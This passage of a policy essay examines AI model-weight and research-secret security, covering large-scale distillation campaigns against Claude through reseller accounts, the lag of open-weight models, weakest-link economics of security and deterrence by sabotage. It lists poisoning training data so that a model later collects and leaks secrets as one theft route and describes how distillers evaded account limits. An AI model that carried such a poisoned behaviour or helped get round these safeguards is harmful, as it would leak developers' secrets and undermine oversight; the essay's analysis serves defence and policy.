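|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools over long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. On average, each account in the three campaigns sent about 700 requests, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have done little to stop the copying. Anthropic looked instead for patterns across accounts, such as matching internet addresses and thousands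 of near-identical prompts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had replied to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. Outsiders can't check the records Anthropic used to identify the companies, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. But OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a congressional committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and saying that Chinese companies were getting round its restrictions through third-party services. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training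 on others' work without permission.

The copying seems to have grown since then. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, says Anthropic named seven companies in September. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Some companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, so stricter account checks might not have stopped them. Also in September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

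### What does the student learn?

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" but that Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely.

Better evidence comes from models whose developers distilled them openly. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports scores for DeepSeek's R1 model and several smaller "student" models distilled from it. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The students also did worse than R1 on difficult science questions, so a small student can pick up only part of what its teacher can do.

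Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At four bytes a token, 4 billion tokens are 16 gigabytes, far less than the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data that can protect the weights therefore can't stop distillation, because the developer has to send answers to its customers.

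Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less computing power. That saving probably isn't enough for companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) to catch up, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two of them combined. A company that distils still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and its model may do well on familiar tests but worse on other work.

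The student also doesn't reliably inherit the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic warns. But it can't learn from answers the teacher never gives. If classifiers block questions about biological weapons, distillation should transfer little of that knowledge directly. Hacking skills are harder to withhold, because they draw on the coding and tool use that the three companies wanted. A developer can prevent distillation completely only by keeping a model off the market, though selling it only to a few trusted customers would prevent nearly all of it.

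Short of that, Anthropic says it is building better detection, sharing evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Klein said there was no immediate, complete fix.

### Why are research secrets harder to guard than a file?

Rivals can also try to learn how a leading developer built its model. This know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", covers better ways to train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to about an eighth in two years, and a rival who learns the methods gets the whole reduction at once.

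A thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. For example, someone who stole the technique of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it could have made all their later models much easier to use.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Most also appear in the earlier report, but six are new:

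- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later collects and leaks secrets

The 20 experts consulted for the study were most worried about people, including staff who reveal information at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

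Many of the defences that protect weights rely on the file being huge and on the developer knowing where every copy is. At the limit in the earlier example, 13 kilobits a second, stealing a terabyte would take 20 years, but a page of notes would get through in about two seconds. An employer also can't delete what departing staff remember. Even the most valuable ideas can be simple. Participants in the study said that the central idea behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

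The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker. Each builds on the matching level for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

| Level | Attackers | What it mainly involves |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Ordinary good practice, with access only for those who need it |
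| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal classification of secrets, a programme against insiders, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | States | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. This hampers researchers, who often make progress by discussing each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. They don't say which insights a developer should protect. Some stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because somebody else has the same idea.

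Even if a developer hides how it built a product, selling it shows rivals that it is possible, and they can also learn a lot from that. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. A rival who knows the method still has to train a model, which might take another three months.

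### How far behind are the followers?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the clearest measure of how fast other developers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compares models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

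Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones, and the index leaves out closed models that no customer can use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap could be nearly eight months.

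The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes the two ends of the range to different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a Claude model from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

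These figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The more important question for security is how long the followers will take to catch up to what the leaders can do now. The blogger scaling01 makes this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that answering the second question requires a forecast. AISI likewise says its results don't predict when an open model will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

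Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei could still be right, because a model can match another on general tests but be worse at hacking. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but was significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

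Catching up also gets cheaper. If a model's final training run costs $100 million and the cost halves every eight months, an equally good model costs $12.5 million to train two years later. That figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

Using the capability becomes cheaper too. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

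### How much time can perfect security buy?

Suppose a developer builds a dangerous model, and T months later somebody else publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one. Perfect weight security can keep that level of capability safe for at most T months. After that, anyone can download the published model, however well the first developer guards its own.

Suppose that once everyone has the capability, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% a year. If nobody else would have built the model, perfect security would prevent all of that risk. If T is four months, the world is exposed for 20 of the first 24 months, and if T is twelve months, for 12 of them. The table also shows the case where defenders start work when the first model is finished and halve the risk eight months later. All the figures are invented.

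| Months until others publish | Chance of catastrophe within two years | The same, if defenders halve the danger after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 25% |
| 4 | 31% | 19% |
| 12 | 20% | 10% |

Without better defences, a four-month delay achieves little, while a twelve-month delay avoids almost half the risk. Better defences make the twelve-month delay even more useful, because defenders finish building them before anyone can download the model. With a four-month delay, defenders finish four months after the model becomes available to download.

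T can be longer than the measured lag of open models, because a rival that matches the capability may keep its own weights closed and add safeguards. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. T can also be shorter for a particular enemy, since a state might build an equivalent model in secret.

### Is weight security futile, then?

T, the time until others have the capability, depends partly on how well developers protect their models and methods. So a four-month forecast doesn't by itself make it pointless to spend billions of dollars on secure buildings.

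A thief who steals the weights on the day training ends doesn't have to wait T months, and may build the next model sooner too. Distillation also shortens the wait. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the measured lag of four months would be longer without distillation.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year and that better methods add a gain of about threefold, or 15-fold combined. If distillation lets a follower manage with a third of the computing power, losing it would set that follower back by about five months, turning a four-month lag into nine. The two-thirds saving is only a guess at what "several times less" means, and distillation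 may not help equally with every ability.

Secrecy about methods could lengthen the delay further, though probably not by as much as its supporters hope. Followers have their own ideas, and leaders read the followers' papers. A developer that stops its staff from discussing their work may also slow itself down and reduce its lead.

### Using the delay to adapt

A second answer is that secrecy won't last, but security can delay the spread of a capability. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". During this time, defenders who can use the best closed models can, for example, repair software or start screening orders for synthetic DNA before everyone has the same abilities without safeguards. On this view, developers and governments should judge security by whether it gives defenders enough time, and the delay helps only if defenders use it.

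Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can also stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because many defenders can't keep up with attackers. He points out that a hospital can't adapt in the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its tactics.

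Security fixes can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is an argument for delivering updates faster, because delaying a model's publication does little to protect users who are still waiting for the fix.

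A more basic objection concerns biological weapons, where weaknesses take a long time to fix. A four-month delay leaves little time to adapt, so the case for trying to prevent access for as long as possible is stronger. That would require keeping rivals' models closed as well, which no single developer can do.

Defenders also can't tell how long they have, because they learn T only when somebody publishes an equivalent model. A cautious plan would assume that the delay will be short and start with the most important repairs.

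The delay could also grow. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, which could widen their lead even if followers' share of computing power stays the same. Weight security would then protect a larger lead, and the leader would lose much more from a theft.

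## Does weak security at one developer lower the limit for everyone?

Even if a developer protects its weights well, somebody could steal an equally dangerous model from a competitor. The argument that one company's weak security lowers the safe limit for everyone has three steps.

A stolen model endangers people everywhere, not only its developer's customers. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish points out that people willing to steal a model are probably also willing to skip the precautions its developer planned. For example, OpenAI once planned to use human-level AI systems for research on controlling stronger ones. A thief could instead use the same systems to make AI more powerful.

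Next, if several developers hold comparable models, a thief needs only the least protected one.

A developer can't safely use its lead to be more cautious if somebody can steal its model. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to use six months of that year for safety tests. If a rival copies the model in the first month, it can start building on it immediately, without running the tests. The company may not know it has lost its lead. Weak security gives a leader a reason to hurry, even when no rival is close to catching up through its own research.

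### The weakest link

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares ways that individual contributions to a public good can combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution does.

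The security of comparable models nearly follows the weakest-link rule. In an invented example, a careful developer has a 3% chance of having its model stolen each year, and a careless one has a 30% chance. The chance that neither model is stolen is 97% of 70%, or about 68%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 32%.

| Theft chance, careful developer | Theft chance, careless developer | Chance of at least one theft | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe given access |
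|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 32% | 0.31% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 30% | 0.33% |
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 3.3% | 3% |

The last column uses the earlier tolerance of 0.1% a year. The limit hardly moves if the careful developer makes theft ten times less likely, but it rises more than fivefold if the careless developer does the same. Once the careless developer has caught up, the careful developer's improvement becomes valuable because it nearly halves the remaining chance of theft (last row).

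These figures treat the two thefts as independent. A thief who needs only one copy might go straight to the careless developer, in which case the careful one's extra security would achieve even less.

The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each have an independent 3% chance of losing a comparable model, there is a 26% chance that at least one does.

### Do developers have a reason to do their share?

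People tend to provide too little of a public good because each hopes that others will provide it. Hirshleifer found that this problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can rely on others to make up for a link they have neglected. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory's predictions, including that people free-ride least under this rule.

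But the parties may want very different levels of protection. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. Under the weakest-link rule, each party's payoff is:

P(lowest effort) × v − c × own effort

Here P is the chance that the system works, v is the value of a working system to the party, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Each party will match the other's effort until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that party. The party that gains least relative to its costs therefore sets the level of effort for both, and the other has no reason to do more.

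Suppose each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the chance of failure is e⁻ˣ for effort x. A party then stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to c/v. If that ratio is 3% for one party and 30% for the other, both stop at 30%. If they value success equally, the best chance of failure for them jointly is the average of the two ratios, 16.5%.

AI developers differ in two ways. A careful company's model is worth a great deal to it, so it still gains from protecting the model and won't let its security drop all the way to the careless company's level. The calculation also counts only the two parties' losses, but most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so the best level for society is much safer than 16.5%.

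Varian also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because the weakest member of a larger group is likely to be weaker. Ladish similarly expects that some AI companies would still have relatively weak security even if a government required all of them to aim for SL5.

### How do company policies spread the effect?

The developers' own safety policies can turn a competitor's weak security into a reason for accepting less.

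Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but it can judge lower security adequate, for example if it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google's framework doesn't specify which similar model to compare against, so if one competitor protects its model at SL4 and another at SL2, matching the second might be enough. Google may also adjust a recommendation if a model can't do anything meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security, because extra protection would then have limited benefit. Google calls its recommended levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

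Google makes a similar comparison when it decides whether to release a model that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. If an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much risk. For models that speed up AI research, Google doesn't list competitors' safeguards as a factor in that decision, but the clause about matching their security still applies.

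Anthropic argues against a careful developer pausing alone because the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy makes this argument harder to use quietly. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because its own model adds little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

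Besides promising to delay in certain circumstances, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Comparison with competitors can therefore lead a company to strengthen its security as well as weaken it.

### The trouble with counting only what you add

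Suppose four developers have comparable models, and each has an independent 30% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is 76%. If one developer made theft impossible, the chance would fall only to 66%, so each can truthfully say that its weak security adds just 10 percentage points. The four contributions add up to about 41 points, although the developers together cause all 76. No developer counts the other 35 points, because each takes the other three's weak security as given.

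*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's rules on competitors developed. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Until the 2026 version, Anthropic started from strong protections that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will add stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

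The starting point matters because Anthropic expects it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply. Doubt about a competitor's security was a reason to keep the stronger protections under the earlier rule, but now such doubt leaves the weaker ones in place.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open about their risks. They also point out that an escape clause rewards a company for arguing that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

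They still support the new policy on balance. They think the collective problem is real, and that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep. Anthropic (2026) said it could have defined its higher security levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Some evidence suggests that standards can rise together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in total that have followed Anthropic. But publishing a policy is much cheaper than building a secure data centre, so we can't infer that companies would copy an expensive security measure as readily.

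The argument that one company's restraint changes little also applies better to pausing than to security. A company that stops training for a year may lose its place among the leaders. Keeping fewer copies of its weights and vetting its staff would burden it too, but it could still compete. Competition is therefore a fair reason for a company not to adopt SL5 when its rivals haven't, but a poor reason to neglect less demanding measures.

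### Where the argument is weaker

The two developers in the example had equally dangerous models. If the careless developer's model is much less capable, its weak security matters less. Suppose the careful developer's model would give anyone with unguarded access a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless developer's model would give them a 2% chance. If the yearly chance of theft is 3% at the careful developer and 30% at the careless one, each adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk. Cutting the chance of theft tenfold at either developer would then reduce the total from 1.2% to 0.66%.

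This reply may hold only for a few months. Once the laggard builds a model as dangerous as the leader's, its share of the risk rises from 0.6% to 6% unless it has improved its security. A regulator who waited until then to ask for better security would be too late, because secure buildings take years to plan and construct.

A developer also still controls its own contribution to the risk, even if it can't control the total. In the first example, the careful developer's improvement cut the chance of a theft only from 32% to 30%. But if both models carry a 20% chance of catastrophe given access, that cut lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost 0.4 percentage points a year, nearly four times the entire tolerance. The improvement may therefore be worth making even though it won't make the world safe. The reduction would be smaller if the thief went to the careless developer instead.

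The weakest-link rule also doesn't apply to a model that nobody else can match. A thief who wants the most advanced model has to steal it from the company that built it, however careless its competitors are. The risk of someone getting its newest capabilities without permission therefore depends on that company's own security. This case matters most for automated AI research, where even a short lead could be valuable.

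At the other extreme, some capabilities are available for anyone to download. According to multipliercg, most of the leading publicly known Chinese models are completely open-weight. If a closed model is no more dangerous than one of these, securing it better won't raise the shared limit.

The argument is therefore strongest for capabilities that several closed developers have and no open model yet matches. The number of such developers changes with each release. In January, a developer may be the only one with a certain capability, so the risk depends mainly on its own security. By May, two competitors may have the capability too, and the risk also depends on theirs. By September, somebody may have published an equivalent model, and the first developer's security no longer affects the risk.

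### Can tight security make things worse?

Better security could encourage a race or discourage one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Proponents expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else. The paper represents their reasoning with a table of payoffs for two countries.

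| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 2 each |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would score higher if neither raced than if both did. This depends only on how the scores rank.

If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less than 4 and losing is worth more than 0. Secure weights widen the gap between winning and losing, which could push both sides to go faster. But they also let a leader slow down without a less careful rival stealing its model. Whether that reduces the danger depends on whether the leader uses the time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the reasoning behind the table. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and argue that racing is in nobody's interest because it greatly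 raises the risks of war and of losing control of AI.

Secrecy can also hide problems from people who might object to them. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some information that is important for judging the risk is also highly sensitive. That is a sensible precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important. The company relies on those employees to report such omissions, which make an outside review compulsory for its most capable models.

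Anthropic has limited the harm from redactions in two ways. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it can't withhold material from outside reviewers merely because the material is sensitive. But it may give different sections to different reviewers, so it's possible that no single outsider will see the whole argument.

Concentration of power may be the hardest drawback of centralisation to avoid. Fewer developers means fewer places to steal from, and in the earlier example, replacing ten companies with one would cut the chance of a theft from 26% to 3%. Ladish sees this as a strong argument for centralising the most advanced work, but he is also "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control of such powerful technology. Weight security doesn't protect the public from the people who legitimately control the model. A single project would also be a much more attractive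 target, so its chance of theft might be higher than 3%.

### Should a superpower's weights be safe from other superpowers?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that trying to secure model weights against the most capable states would be a mistake. They would protect weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who want to publish a model for ideological reasons. These attackers belong mostly to RAND's OC3 class, so the aim is closer to SL3 than to SL5.

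Part of their case is that closing every route for state espionage could take years. They say that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other staff might not pass a government security check. Dismissing all these people would send their skills abroad, and a company would have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site.

The other part concerns deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it thinks the project could lead to domination or a loss of control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

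- spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
- stealing weights and secretly damaging training runs
- openly attacking data centres or power plants with software
- attacking them physically
- attacking many data centres, or targets that have nothing to do with AI

Because each side knows the other can do this, neither should dare to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so both were safer if they stayed vulnerable. They therefore want formal understandings that states won't fortify their data centres.

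Ladish comes to the opposite conclusion about security. He thinks developers need SL5, because the most capable states will probably make stealing from the leading AI companies a high priority, and a thief would probably be less careful with a model than its developer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace, although they think carefully designed deterrence may have a place. They warn that such threats could lead to military escalation. If a project could resist hacking and sabotage, a rival could threaten it only with a missile attack, which would make the balance unstable.

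This last point partly supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. SL5 security doesn't stop missiles, and they say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic ones. Building underground would take three to five times as long as usual. A state faced with an SL5 data centre would lose its quieter options but could still use violent ones. On this reasoning, better security could make a crisis more dangerous even while making theft less likely.

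But their middle course is hard to maintain. An isolated network and strict staff vetting keep out both thieves and saboteurs, so a company that stays vulnerable to a rival's sabotage also stays vulnerable to its theft. The rival might then fail to protect its stolen copy from terrorists, whom all three writers consider the greater danger. AI is also making criminals better at hacking, so security that is just strong enough to stop terrorists today may soon have to stop attackers as capable as today's states.

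Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that saboteurs have cover because training runs are unpredictable and a failure may look like bad luck. A developer that blames bad luck won't learn that its rival objects, and may start again.

The position is most persuasive as a warning about how states would interpret a sudden change in security. If a country moved its best developers behind SL5 defences without explanation, its rivals could reasonably suspect that it was seeking a monopoly. That risk is a stronger reason to explain the change and allow some form of inspection than to leave the weights where a foreign intelligence agency can take them.

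### Raising the lowest standard

If the least secure developer limits everybody, the obvious remedy is a minimum security standard for all developers with models above a given level of capability. Varian's model suggests how to enforce one. Under strict liability, one party has to compensate the other whenever the system fails, however careful the first party was. This works badly under the weakest-link rule because the system needs effort from both parties, and the one that expects full compensation has no reason to make any.

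A negligence rule works better. A court or regulator sets a level of care, and a party pays only if it fell short. If the level is right and one party meets it, the other's best choice is to meet it too. The standard also gives everyone a common target. This is useful because parties can otherwise settle at any of several low levels of effort, since nobody gains by being careful alone when everyone else is careless.

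The liability model assumes that a court can find the careless party and make it pay. After an AI catastrophe, investigators might not know which company's AI model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed what that company owns. Regular checks beforehand therefore matter more than lawsuits afterwards.

Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety, and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work until governments arrange it. Shared auditors would also help a company keep a promise to match its rivals' protection, which it can't do without knowing what they have. An auditor could confirm that all of them had reached a certain level without telling any of them how the others' defences worked.

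Williams and Freund note that Anthropic blames its limited use of outside review on the lack of established review organisations. They suggest that Anthropic could help such organisations form by committing to work with them. They also argue that if the real problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation.

Governments can make a high security standard easier to meet. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes better vetting, shared intelligence, and warnings to developers about people whom another company fired for being serious security risks. Ladish adds that governments have the best attackers to test a developer's defences, but he thinks the best defenders mostly work at technology companies, and he doesn't want the state to take over all of the security work. The American government's own security has failed before, when Chinese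 state hackers stole 22 million records from its personnel office, including information that could be used to blackmail staff.

If the weakest-link argument is right, public money reduces the shared risk most when it goes to the least secure developer with a dangerous model. That may be the company that has spent least on its own protection, so the help could reward neglect. A government could avoid this by offering the help to every developer and making the minimum standard compulsory.

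A national standard can't protect a country from the theft of model weights from developers abroad. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence they accept, so that they don't compete by weakening those rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international ban, based on the treaty against biological weapons, on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Rival countries could support such a ban out of self-interest, since a terrorist with a new virus would threaten them all.

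Countries might pay for each other's security. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because it feared where they might end up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this example to argue for encouraging China to safeguard its AI chips, and the same reasoning applies to weights. If a Chinese developer has the least protected copy of a dangerous closed model, the US government may gain more safety by helping to secure that copy than by adding more defences at home. The help would have to keep out criminals and terrorists without revealing either country's methods.

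Each side of an agreement would need a way to check that the other was complying. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, suggests using AI systems as inspectors, though it calls the idea speculative. These systems could examine a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was complying, whereas a human inspector might learn secrets and leak them. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspecting system, and a secure data centre would have to let that system in without giving spies another way to reach the weights.
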